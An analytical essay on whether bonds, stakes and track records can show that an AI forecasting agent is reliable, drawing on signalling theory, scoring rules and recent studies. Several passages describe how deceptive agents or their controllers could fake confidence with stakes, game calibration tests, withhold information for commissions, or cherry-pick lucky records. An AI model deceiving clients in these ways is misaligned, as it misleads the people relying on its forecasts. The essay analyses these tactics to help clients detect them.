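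A prize for the top forecaster does more damage, because it rewards exaggeration. Suppose 100 agents with identical knowledge compete on ten unrelated questions, each with a 60% chance of a "yes". If they all say 60%, each has a 1% chance of winning the tie-break. If one agent switches to 100% on every question, its expected Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.40, but it beats all the others if at least nine answers are "yes". That gives it nearly a 5% chance of the prize. A client that hires whichever agent tops a leaderboard offers the same kind of prize, even if the leaderboard scores each forecast with a proper scoring rule.

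### Whether a large stake means high confidence

Many betting systems let the agent choose its stake, and it would be convenient if a client could read confidence from the amount. One theory of betting supports this. The Kelly criterion, which Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, use as the ideal for their betting test, maximises the long-run growth of a bankroll. If a bet wins *w* dollars for every dollar staked, a Kelly bettor stakes the fraction

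$$f = q - \frac{1-q}{w}$$

of everything it has. At even odds this is 2*q* − 1, so a bettor at 60% stakes a fifth of its bankroll and one at 90% stakes four fifths.

The client has to know the agent's bankroll to infer its belief from the stake. In the bet of $1,000 against $250, *w* is 0.25. A $1,000 bond from an agent with $2,000 implies a belief of 90%, while the same bond from an agent with $100,000 implies 80.2%, barely above the break-even point. In an open market, the controller may keep the rest of its money at addresses the client doesn't know about.

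In December 2025, Todasco tested whether language models stake more when they are more likely to be right (*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*). Six models answered 100 maths and logic questions. Three others, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking, then predicted which of those answers were correct. They saw each question and a short description of each answering model, without its name, and got the results after every 25 questions.

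In the control condition, the predictors answered only yes or no. In the incentive condition, they also staked between 1 and 100,000 units of a fictional currency, LLMCoin, at even odds. They started with a million coins and were told to finish with as many as possible. Each predictor went through each condition three times, for a total of nine runs and 5,400 predictions per condition.

The predictors were right 81.5% of the time with stakes and 79.1% without. If stakes made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 9% of the time (*p* = .089), so the experiment doesn't establish that betting improved accuracy. From the first round to the last, accuracy rose by 12.0 percentage points with stakes and 2.9 without (*p* = .011). Part of that difference arose because the runs with stakes were four points behind in the first round.

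The stakes themselves were more informative:

| Stake in coins | Predictions | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Of the 170 largest bets, 168 (98.8%) won. Timing may explain part of this, because predictors could bet more in later rounds, when they had also learned more. The average bankroll grew from 1 million coins to 4.3 million by the start of the last round, while accuracy rose from 75% to 87%. Timing can't explain all of it, since 98.8% is well above even the last round's accuracy.

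A predictor could also do well by betting heavily on four of the six answering models, because each was right at least 90% of the time on these questions. The control group gave no confidence ratings, so the experiment can't show that a client learns more from a stake than from an unstaked confidence rating. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), models forecast football matches and stated their confidence with nothing at stake. Their accuracy still rose from 49.8% in the least confident group of forecasts to 73.1% in the most confident.

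The experiment's main weakness as evidence about a market with cheats is that the predictors had no reason to mislead anyone. The coins were worthless outside the experiment, and no client used the stakes to decide whom to hire. The predictions with the smallest stakes were right 73.9% of the time, so at even odds a 40,000-coin bet on one of them would have gained about 19,000 coins on average. A model that faked confidence by raising its stakes on its weakest predictions, up to the limit of its budget, would on average have gained coins. The link between stake and accuracy came from the predictors' habits, and the payment rule gave them no incentive to maintain it.

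### Later tests, some with real money

The 2026 studies suggest that these habits vary by model. In the World Cup experiment, the models also placed pretend bets of up to $100 a match, which Ding and colleagues settled at real odds. The correlation between stake and stated confidence was 0.85 for Grok, 0.54 for Gemini and 0.53 for ChatGPT, but −0.20 for Claude.

Claude's negative figure doesn't necessarily reflect a mistake. At market odds, a sensible bettor stakes more where it thinks the price is wrong, which may well be on an outsider. Claude bet most on unlikely results that it considered underpriced, although it lost 18% of what it staked. A client would therefore have been wrong to take a large stake as a sign that Claude thought the result likely.

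It is also unclear how strongly a penalty affects a model's choices. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that gained one point for a correct answer, lost points for a wrong one, and could decline to answer. At a penalty of 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models almost never declined, even on very hard questions, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Scores improved when the researchers used each model's stated confidence to decide whether it should answer or decline.

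Stronger models seem to act more consistently on their stated probabilities. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models about kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. They presented each decision in three forms with equivalent payoffs: a probability threshold, a pair of penalties for the two kinds of error, and a bet. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to say yes when the decision was framed as a bet. In the strongest models this effect largely disappeared, and a single stated probability predicted their other choices more than 90% as well as the rest of their answers combined. If the controller is honest, a client could simply ask such a model for its probability.

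Real money hasn't made stakes easier to interpret. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026, and all six lost 16% to 31% of it. When the models added to a position, some won more than 80% of the time and others less than 40%. A bettor who usually loses can still profit by buying at low enough prices, but Zhang and colleagues found that the less successful models also lost money on the positions they had enlarged. In Alpha Arena, six models traded cryptocurrency contracts with real money and gave a confidence score with each order. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that these scores did not track performance.

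*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) followed a larger group of 3,505 agents that traded their users' cryptocurrency for 21 days. It found no sign that the agents could collectively predict whether prices would rise or fall, so they had little skill to reveal. None of these experiments rewarded an agent for convincing a client to trust it, so even the agents trading real money had no motive to bluff.

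Sometimes a stake doesn't reflect any judgment by the model. Grady and colleagues had five models bet simulated money on a past season of English football. Nearly all of them discussed the Kelly criterion, but in seven of the 25 runs the model wrote code to apply it and never used that code. One run of Kimi K2.5 ended with an accidental bet of 98% of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton. A public record of that bet would have made the model look nearly certain of the result.

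A controller, rather than the model, can also choose the stake. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept the forecaster fixed and found that separate rules for selecting and sizing bets materially improved the results. A similar controller could post the maximum bond on every forecast, whatever probability the model gives. If the odds match the agent's real probability, a $10,000 bond costs no more on average than a $100 bond, apart from fees and interest. A controller with enough money to cover the losses can therefore make every forecast look confident.

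## When a bond separates reliable agents from unreliable ones

A large bond is evidence of reliability only if an unreliable agent would lose by posting the same one. The economist Michael Spence set out this condition in 1973 using the example of education. Suppose some workers produce goods worth 1 and others produce goods worth 2, and employers can't tell them apart. Schooling doesn't raise anyone's output, but the effort of a year's schooling is equivalent to losing 1 for the less productive workers and 0.5 for the more productive ones. Employers pay 2 to anyone with enough schooling and 1 to everybody else.

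If employers ask for a year and a half of schooling, an abler worker spends 0.75 to gain 1. A less able worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain, so he doesn't go to school. Any requirement between one and two years has this effect, which economists call separation. Employers learn nothing from a shorter requirement, which everybody meets, or a longer one, which nobody meets. Economists call this pooling.

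*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) describes how pooling arises among AI agents when advertising an ability is free. Unreliable agents copy the claims of reliable ones, customers treat them all alike, and no agent earns a return on becoming reliable. Claims separate reliable agents from unreliable ones once overclaiming costs an agent more than it earns, provided that honest agents can still afford to make their claims.

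### Why polished work has become a weaker signal

A carefully written job application used to signal a worker's reliability, much as schooling signals ability in Spence's model. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a large online market for short-term work. Before language models spread, tailoring an application one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less. Tailoring took effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to finish the job. After language models spread, employers put much less value on tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker they hired would finish.

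Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site after it introduced a one-click letter-writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. The tool helped weak writers most, so good letters stood out less. Employers relied more on reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. That favours established workers over newcomers, and an unknown agent would be in the same position as a newcomer.

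The extent of the damage is less certain. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which applications reveal nothing, and found that employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages after the tool arrived, although employers could still have been choosing worse workers.

In the model in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026), able people sometimes have to produce much better work to stand out from AI-assisted imitators, and the extra effort can outweigh what AI saves them. They do better with evidence that AI can't easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. A bond seems to be this kind of evidence too, because AI can write a polished application for pennies but can't reduce the loss from forfeiting a $1,000 bond.

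### The range of bonds that works

Let *V* be what an agent gains from a client's trust, *a* the chance that its forecast is right, and *r* the cost of locking up each dollar until the forecast settles. Suppose for now that the agent wins nothing from the bond-taker. A bond of *B* dollars then costs it *B*(1 − *a*) in forfeitures on average, plus *Br* in interest, so posting the bond pays only if

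$$V > B(1-a+r).$$

If reliable agents are right with probability *a<sub>R</sub>* and unreliable ones with the lower probability *a<sub>U</sub>*, the bond separates them when

$$\frac{V}{1-a_U+r} < B < \frac{V}{1-a_R+r}.$$

If *V* = $100, *r* = 0.01, and the two agents have accuracies of 0.95 and 0.70, the limits are 100/0.31 and 100/0.06, so bonds between about $323 and $1,667 separate them. A $1,000 bond costs the reliable agent $60 on average and the unreliable one $310, so only the reliable agent posts it. A $200 bond costs the unreliable agent only $62 on average, so both agents post it. A $2,000 bond costs even the reliable agent $120 on average, so neither does.

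The limits shift with the rules and the agents:

| Change to the example | Smallest bond | Largest bond |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | $323 | $1,667 |
| The client trusts the agent only after a correct forecast | $226 | $1,583 |
| Locking up a dollar costs 10 cents | $250 | $667 |
| 40% of forfeitures fail | $526 | $2,500 |
| The unreliable agent is right 90% of the time | $909 | $1,667 |
| A bond-taker pays $250 per $1,000 if the forecast is right | $741 | No limit |

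Slow settlement narrows the range because interest costs both types the same. Failed forfeitures raise the smallest useful bond. Do Minh, of Vietnam National University, derives a similar threshold and calculates that a 40% failure rate raises the minimum stake by a factor of 1.67, which is 1/0.6. (The factor is slightly lower in the table, since the agent also pays interest.)

In the last row, the bond-taker puts up money again, as in the central bank example. A reliable agent now profits from the bet itself, so no bond is too large for it. This works only while the bond-taker offers reliable and unreliable agents the same odds. A bond-taker who knew each agent's accuracy would offer each one fair odds. Neither type would then lose money on average, and both could post up to $10,000 for the cost of the interest.

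The row with 90% accuracy shows how AI weakens money as a signal too. Losing a dollar costs as much as before, but an agent with no skill of its own can lose less often by renting a good model or copying a market price. Reliable agents must then post $909 instead of $323 to stand apart, much as able workers in Vaccari's model have to write better letters. An easy question weakens the signal even more. If everybody knows that an event is 95% likely, reliable and unreliable agents are both right 95% of the time, and no bond can separate them.

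Field evidence is thin. In a study of Bittensor, a network that pays providers of machine-learning models, Do found across 18,101 observations that providers with a stake earned 15.4 times the incentive scores of those without. As Do acknowledges, this comparison can't establish that staking reveals quality, because successful providers also have more money to stake. Do also warns that a stake stops being informative when nearly everyone posts one, and that some people hold stakes only because they expect the token's price to rise.

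### When agents gain different amounts from trust

So far both agents gained $100 from the client's trust. If the unreliable agent gains *V<sub>U</sub>* and the reliable one *V<sub>R</sub>*, a separating bond exists only when

$$\frac{V_U}{V_R} < \frac{1-a_U+r}{1-a_R+r}.$$

In the example the right-hand side is 0.31/0.06, or about 5.2. An unreliable agent that stands to gain $300 raises the smallest useful bond to $968, which is still below the $1,667 that the reliable agent is willing to post. If it stood to gain $600, the smallest useful bond would be $1,935, and no bond the reliable agent would post could separate the two. An agent that planned to steal the client's $10,000 would post up to $32,258.

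*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that attracts more business as its record gets longer and better. At each point the agent can keep working honestly, or take part of the money passing through its hands and start again with a damaged reputation. An agent with a better reputation has more to lose by cheating, but it can also take more, so a bond that was large enough for its first client may be too small for its fiftieth. A larger bond makes cheating less attractive, but it also makes honest work more expensive.

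That cost is much higher for forecasters than for agents that stake money on doing a job. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of agents, calculates a stake of $376,259 for one high-risk task under its middle settings. An honest agent gets this back when it completes the task, so waiting a month for the money costs it about $1,570 at 5% a year. If the same sum backed a forecast, an honest agent that is right 95% of the time would lose about $18,800 on average.

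### Rich deceivers and poor honest agents

The formula doesn't include the controller's wealth, so a $1,000 bond costs an unreliable agent $310 on average whether its controller has $2,000 or $2 million. But a rich controller may have more ways to profit from a reputation. If it can show one record to 20 clients, its *V* is $2,000, while a small honest agent with time for only one client has a *V* of $100. That is a ratio of 20, far above the factor of 5.2, so the deceiver can outbid the honest agent.

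A lack of money is the more common obstacle. An honest agent that is right 95% of the time but has only $200 can't post the $323 bond it needs. Borrowing doesn't help if it is too expensive. Once the honest agent pays 26 cents for each dollar it locks up, while its rivals pay one cent, the most it will post falls to $323, which leaves no range of bond sizes that would separate it from them. A client should therefore be slow to conclude that an agent without a bond is unreliable.

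Limited liability creates a different problem, because the controller may be a company, or just an address, that can lose no more than it holds. If an unreliable agent only has to promise $1,000 and its address holds $200, it risks $60 on average to gain $100. The rules should therefore lock up the whole bond in advance, but the controller may still borrow the money. Suppose it borrows $900 of the $1,000 from a lender who thinks the agent is reliable, charges 6 cents per dollar, and can't pursue the controller if the forecast fails. The controller of an unreliable agent then pays the lender $54 and bears an average cost of $31 on its own $100. The total of $85 is less than the $100 gain, so it posts a bond that would have cost it $310 on average without the loan.

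A language model owns nothing, so someone else always bears the loss when a bond is forfeited. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) proposes treating an AI adviser as an economic agent whose payoff depends on the facts and on its conversation with the user, but not on what later happens to the user. A bond forfeited after the conversation would not affect that payoff either. The loss can still influence later forecasts if the controller responds by replacing the model, retraining it or rewriting its instructions.

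The bond tests the controller's opinion of its model, which can be wrong. A controller that sincerely believes its model is right 95% of the time will post $1,000 and expect to pay $60. If the real figure is 70%, it should expect to pay $310, but a client can't distinguish it from a controller with a good model until the losses accumulate. Models were overconfident on Kalshi questions, so honest mistakes of this size are quite possible.

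### Contracts that only an expert would accept

To choose a bond in the separating range, the client must know roughly how accurate the two types are. *Contracts and uncertainty* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2007) proves that a client that knows less cannot, in general, write a contract that only a real expert would sign. If a contract is attractive to an informed expert whatever probability the expert has found, it is also attractive to somebody who knows nothing.

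A simple contract illustrates the proof. The forecaster gets a $10 fee and says whether the central bank will cut its rate. It wins $1,000 if it is right and loses $1,000 if it is wrong. An expert who knows the true probability picks the likelier side and so expects at least $10, even when the chance is exactly 50%. An ignorant forecaster can toss a coin, which gives it an even chance of being right whether or not the cut comes, so it also expects $10. Olszewski and Sandroni considered an ignorant forecaster that signs only if it expects to gain even in the worst case, and it still signs. The result extends to any number of forecasts as long as the payments are capped, which limited liability ensures.

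The contract's weakness is that it has to reward an expert who reports 50%. Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues (2011), in *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued*, argue that a client who already believes 50% gains nothing from such an expert, however much work went into the report. They consider experts whose beliefs are limited to a certain set of probabilities, and show that screening is possible under conditions related to the convexity of that set. A set is convex if it contains every average of its members. Roughly, the condition is that no average of an expert's possible reports equals what the client already believes.

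Suppose the expert would only ever report a probability of at most 10% or at least 90%. The client can offer $100 for naming the right side and demand $300 for naming the wrong one. At 90% the expert expects

$$0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 300 = 60$$

dollars, while someone tossing a coin expects to lose $100. An expert who concluded that the chance really was 50% would refuse too, but the client loses nothing by that.

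For bonded forecasts, this means agents should be free to decline a question, and a client should give credit only for forecasts that differ from what it could already have known. In an open market, the natural baseline is the public price. An agent that copies Polymarket's prices may look like an expert to a client who never checks them. The agent does know more than this client, but the client could have got the same information for free.

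The penalty must also offset what an agent gains from being trusted, which these contracts leave out. If looking like an expert is worth $100 to the coin-tosser, it breaks even on the terms above, so the client must demand more than $300 for a wrong answer.

Alternatively, the client can try to make ignorant forecasters harmless. One of Sandroni's contracts, described on the legal scholarship review site Jotwell, combines a fixed fee with a bonus or penalty for doing better or worse than the client's prior belief. An ignorant forecaster who fears the worst case does best by repeating that belief, which earns the fixed fee and misleads nobody, but one who wants attention has other reasons to depart from it.

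In *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, Barreras and Riascos (2019) pay each of two forecasters a small fee plus its rival's Brier score minus its own. Suppose the fee is $20 and each point of difference is worth $1,000. An informed forecaster expects at least $20 whatever its rival does. If the true probability is 90% and an ignorant forecaster says 50%, its squared error of 0.16 costs it $160 against an informed rival, so it expects to lose $140 after the fee. An ignorant forecaster that judges contracts by their worst case would therefore refuse this one.

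An ignorant forecaster that judges offers by their average payoff would accept if it put the chance of meeting an informed rival below one in eight. Barreras and Riascos point out that if both forecasters are ignorant and give the same forecast, each collects the fee. That is a real danger with AI agents, since the models in the World Cup experiment agreed on most matches.

### Bonds that somebody else posts

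Insurance can answer the complaint that bonds favour the rich. In construction, a contractor that can't deposit enough to cover a failed project has long been able to buy a performance bond from an insurer, which pays if the contractor doesn't deliver. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for agents that must handle a client's money before anyone can check the result. An underwriter estimates the risk, charges a premium and promises to reimburse the client, and it can require the agent to put up collateral. In *Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2025), the insurer posts the whole stake, and the agent may add a deductible, the part of a loss that it bears itself.

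In the running example, a guarantor that knows the agents' accuracy and charges only its costs would back a $1,000 bond for $60 if the agent is reliable and for $310 if it isn't. With $100 to gain, only the reliable agent buys, and it needs far less money than before. A guarantor that can't tell them apart has to charge everybody the average cost. If fewer than 84% of applicants are reliable, that average exceeds $100 and nobody buys. If more than 84% are, everybody buys, and the bond no longer separates reliable agents from unreliable ones.

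A deductible can do some of the work that the guarantor's ignorance leaves undone. Let the agent bear the first *D* dollars of the loss and pay 6 cents for each remaining dollar of cover. A reliable agent's total cost is $60 whatever *D* is. An unreliable agent's is

$$0.06(1{,}000-D) + 0.31D = 60 + 0.25D,$$

which passes $100 once *D* is above $160. A poor honest agent then needs a little over $160 for the deductible and about $50 for the premium, instead of $323. But the guarantor has to know what the unreliable agent stands to gain. If that is $300, *D* must exceed $960, and the guarantor covers almost nothing.

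In Hu and Chen's model, an agent behaves honestly if its deductible plus the value of its future business exceeds what it could gain by cheating. The insurer's stake isn't part of this condition because the agent doesn't lose it, but it compensates the client and gives the insurer a reason to investigate the agent.

The client should ask what premium the agent paid as well as how large the bond is. A guarantor may knowingly back an unreliable agent with a $1,000 bond for a $310 premium, and an agent that expects to gain $400 from the client would pay it. A reliable agent could have the same $1,000 bond, but the 31% premium reveals that this agent is unreliable.

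To set that premium, the guarantor needs the agent's full forecasting history, including failures under other addresses, and prompt notice when the controller changes the model or its instructions. It should also check that a forfeited bond won't return to the agent's controller. Hu and Chen propose letting the insurer read the agent's private logs, which would be kept in secure hardware and hidden from the public. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) likewise calls conventional insurers "structurally blind without model-level telemetry". Forecasts are easier to insure than most of what agents do, because the outcomes are public and a guarantor can first test an agent on unpaid questions.

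A guarantor that estimates each agent's reliability well can still lose heavily if the agents fail together. Suppose it backs 1,000 bonds of $1,000, each with a 5% chance of failure. If the failures are independent, the guarantor loses about $50,000 and can easily price that risk. If all the agents run the same model and forecast the same event, it usually loses nothing, but one time in twenty it loses $1 million. Hu and Chen list shared failures among the unsolved problems of their scheme, along with the problems that risky agents tend to seek cover and insured agents tend to take less care.

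Some schemes called insurance don't help an agent with little money. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), an agent's provider deposits its own money to back a specific promise, for example that an email assistant will write only to people on a list. A verifier can check the recorded actions against that promise, which makes claims easier to settle, but the provider still needs enough money for the deposit.

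Commercial insurance for AI agents is scarce. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the risks of frontier AI agents as largely unpriced, and lists incident data, monitoring and pricing among what insurers would have to build. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, launched an insured agent in February 2026, but Afroze reports in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* that AIG and W.R. Berkley are moving to exclude AI liabilities from standard corporate policies and that specialist policies aren't widely available. Most honest agents without capital will probably have to start with small bonds and small clients.

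## How many forecasts it takes to show skill

An agent that can afford only small bonds can still make many forecasts, and a long record may persuade a client more than one large bond. But a good record may come from luck, easy questions or copying a public price rather than from knowledge.

Luck is easiest to rule out when agents differ widely in skill. In the central bank example, a good agent's forecasts come true 90% of the time and an imitator's 60%. If each makes 14 forecasts and the client requires at least 12 to be correct, the good agent passes 84% of the time and the imitator 4%. Smaller differences take more forecasts to detect. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that, in a 50-question tournament, a forecaster 6.5% worse than a perfect one would still beat it 24% of the time.

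An agent can score well on easy questions without any special knowledge. If it forecasts 95% for events that happen 95% of the time, its average Brier score is 0.0475 (lower is better). For events with a 50% chance, even an agent that knows the exact probability averages 0.25. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests models on 3,000 Polymarket questions, therefore compares each score with that of a forecaster who always states the base rate, the overall share of events that happened.

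Copying is harder to detect, because a market price is often a good forecast. If the price implies an 80% chance of a rate cut, a copier is right 80% of the time, and at odds of $1,000 to $250 it breaks even on its bonds on average. If the client counts correct forecasts, it needs more than 80 forecasts for a test that passes 80% of the agents that are right 90% of the time but only 5% of the copiers.

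### Calibration and resolution

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into parts that help separate these explanations. Sort an agent's *N* forecasts into groups by stated probability. Group *k* contains *n<sub>k</sub>* forecasts of probability *r<sub>k</sub>*, and a share *o<sub>k</sub>* of its events happened. Across all groups the share was *ō*. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(r_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}.$$

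Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Calibration error is zero if the agent's 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time, its 20% forecasts 20% of the time, and so on. Resolution is high if the agent sorts events into groups that turn out very differently. Four invented agents show how the parts combine:

| Agent | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
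| Says 80% or 20%, correctly | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Sorts events equally well but says 100% or 0% | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Always says 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always says 95% about events that are 95% likely | 0.0475 | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 |

The agent with the easy questions has by far the best score but no resolution. The overconfident agent is more useful than it looks, since a client who knows its record can treat its 100% forecasts as 80%. The decomposition doesn't show whether an agent is copying market prices, though, because a good market price has both low calibration error and high resolution.

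### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

An agent can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the events it forecasts. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) recounts Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra's proof that someone with no knowledge of the weather can produce forecasts that are always calibrated in the long run.

In one method, the charlatan forecasts only multiples of 10%. Suppose it has rained too often after forecasts of 30% and too rarely after forecasts of 40%. The charlatan tosses a weighted coin to choose between the two. Rain would increase the error at 30% but reduce it at 40%, and a dry day would do the opposite. With the right weights, these effects nearly cancel on average, whatever the weather does. Such a neighbouring pair always exists unless some value is already exactly right, because it can't rain too rarely after a forecast of 0% or too often after one of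 100%. The charlatan can make the remaining error as small as it likes by using a finer scale.

Alvaro Sandroni extended the result in 2003 to any test that uses a fixed number of forecasts and nearly always passes someone who knows the true probabilities. He treated the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If the forecaster knew nature's probabilities, it could pass by stating them. The minimax theorem of game theory then guarantees that the forecaster can pass just as often without knowing them, by using a randomised strategy.

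In *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing. A test based only on the forecasts made as events unfolded can't have this property, so the forecaster must also commit to what it would have predicted had events gone differently. An AI agent could hardly do that without handing over its model.

An agent can pass a calibration test while hiding part of what it knows. Suppose half of the investments it examines have a 90% chance of making money and the others have a 40% chance. The client buys whenever the forecast is above 60%, and the agent earns a commission on each purchase. If the agent forecasts 65% every time, it stays perfectly calibrated and the client buys every investment. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) proves that calibration permits this kind of averaging. The lost information does show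 up in the Brier score, which worsens from 0.165 to about 0.228.

Comparing an agent's forecasts with a rival's makes ignorance harder to hide. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed comparing the probability each forecaster gave to the full set of outcomes that occurred. If two unrelated events both happen, a forecaster who said 80% for each gave that result a probability of 0.64, while a rival who said 50% for each gave it 0.25. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed cross-calibration, which checks, for example, whether events the agent gave a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time both on days when its rival said 70% and on days when it said 10%. On such tests, an ignorant agent can't reliably match a rival who knows the true probabilities.

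Comparing forecasters has limits too. Cross-calibration can end without a verdict, and if both forecasters are ignorant, the winner may just have been luckier. Barreras and Riascos also cite a 2009 paper by Olszewski and Sandroni on how forecasters can manipulate comparative tests. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a payment contract of the kind Olszewski and Sandroni analysed.

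### Comparing an agent with the market price

For many questions the natural rival is the market price. Foresight Arena's Alpha Score is the average, over all questions, of

$$(b-x)^2 - (r-x)^2,$$

where *b* is the market price when forecasts are due, and *r* and *x* are the forecast and the outcome, as in the Brier score. A copier scores zero every time. If the price is 60% and the agent says 80%, the agent scores +0.12 if the event happens and −0.28 if it doesn't.

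If the price is *b*, the agent's forecast is *r* and the real probability is *q*, the expected score is (*b* − *q*)² − (*r* − *q*)². When the price is exactly right, any forecast that differs from it has a negative expected score, even if it is chosen at random. An ignorant agent can therefore beat an accurate price only by luck.

How many forecasts it takes to rule out luck depends on how much the score varies. On one question its standard deviation is 2|*b* − *r*|√(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is 0.15 if the agent departs from the price by 15 percentage points on an event with an even chance. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use these values in a test that 5% of agents with no edge pass, along with 80% of agents with a real edge of *α*. The 80% is the test's power. The number of forecasts it needs is

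$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.487 \times 0.15}{\alpha}\right)^2 \approx \frac{0.139}{\alpha^2}.$$

| Edge over the price | Forecasts needed | Time at 1,400 forecasts a year |
|---:|---:|---|
| 0.05 | 56 | Two weeks |
| 0.02 | 348 | Three months |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | One year |
| 0.005 | 5,567 | Four years |

The formula assumes that the questions are unrelated, so seven questions about the same election should count as fewer than seven. Copied forecasts add no evidence of skill, so if an agent copies the price on 300 of 350 questions, only the other 50 forecasts could show skill.

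An accurate agent needs fewer forecasts to show skill when its forecasts are further from the market price. A perfectly informed agent's expected score grows with the square of that distance, while the noise grows only in proportion to it. Such an agent needs about 275 forecasts to pass the test at 15 points from the price, but only 69 at 30 points. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest scoring only the questions on which the agent clearly disagrees with the market.

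The client with $10,000 needs stronger evidence than the standard test provides. Skilled agents pass it 16 times as often as agents with no edge (80% against 5%), but the client requires a record more than 80 times as common among reliable agents as among unreliable ones. The client could instead require an average score of at least 0.02 over 351 forecasts. Half of the agents with a real edge of 0.02 would pass, as would about one in 160 of those with no edge. That ratio is about 80, which only just reaches the client's threshold.

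However, an agent that departs from the price by 15 points and breaks even does know something, because it has moved in the right direction, though twice as far as it should have. An agent that departs at random from an accurate price does worse, and over about 80 forecasts its chance of averaging at least 0.02 would be below one in 160. A controller with many addresses could still show the client only the luckiest. The client should insist on a minimum score as well as statistical significance, because an ignorant agent that strays from the price by a fraction of a point loses almost nothing and will pass a 5% significance test nearly one time in 20.

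These sample sizes follow from the mathematics, but the paper's leaderboard is simulated. In their April 2026 abstract, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov described a live evaluation of five models over 50 rounds. In May they revised the abstract to call it a simulation and promise live results later, although the introduction still attributes every number to the blockchain. The contracts are live, but the scores, their breakdown into calibration and resolution, and the comparisons between subjects are simulated. Names such as Claude Opus 4.5 are placeholders for invented agents. The best agent had an edge of 0.0049, which would take about 5,800 forecasts to confirm.

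An agent that is less accurate than market prices may still be worth consulting. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that did slightly worse than the prices on heavily traded markets. But a weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system's forecasts, was more accurate than either alone.

### Why trading profit is a poor measure

Trading profit also compares an agent with the market. In support of this measure, Zhang and colleagues argue that buying a contract at 99 cents shows almost nothing, while buying at 20 cents and being right shows that the agent knew something the crowd didn't. But their experiment, in which six models traded with real money, shows that profit also depends on much else.

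On Kalshi, GLM-4.7 lost the smallest share of its money, 16%, although it won only 31% of the bets it held until the outcome. Grok 4.20 won 52% of such bets but lost 20% of its money. On Polymarket, Grok won 71% and lost 1.85%, while GLM won about 10% and lost 0.09%.

Results like these also depend on the price, size and timing of each bet. Grok lost about $2,000 on Kalshi overall, and $928 on a single bet. A client who checked on 6 February would have seen its account up 15.5%, the best of the six models. Five days later it lost 9% in one session, when several related bets settled against it. Trading costs also affect results, since a contract bought for 50 cents may sell for only 48 a moment later. Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled bets on Kalshi were about the weather, so the experiment mostly measured weather forecasting.

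*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) confirms that forecasters can be more accurate than the market and still lose money. It also describes a betting strategy that turns greater accuracy into expected profit. A pilot on Kalshi returned 24.2% over 26 trading days, after trimming. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), models rank differently by Brier score, calibration and return.

Very large profits are harder to attribute to luck. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports a founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. With fair bets, the chance of doing that is at most 1 in 57,000. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation if the trader was chosen in advance, but a more plausible one if people are discussing the trader because of the profit. Even a profit that isn't luck could come from exploiting price differences between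 markets, which doesn't require forecasting.

### How well AI agents forecast now

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The leading system came from Cassi AI. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, but the objection is fair, and the institute lists the same problem among its caveats.

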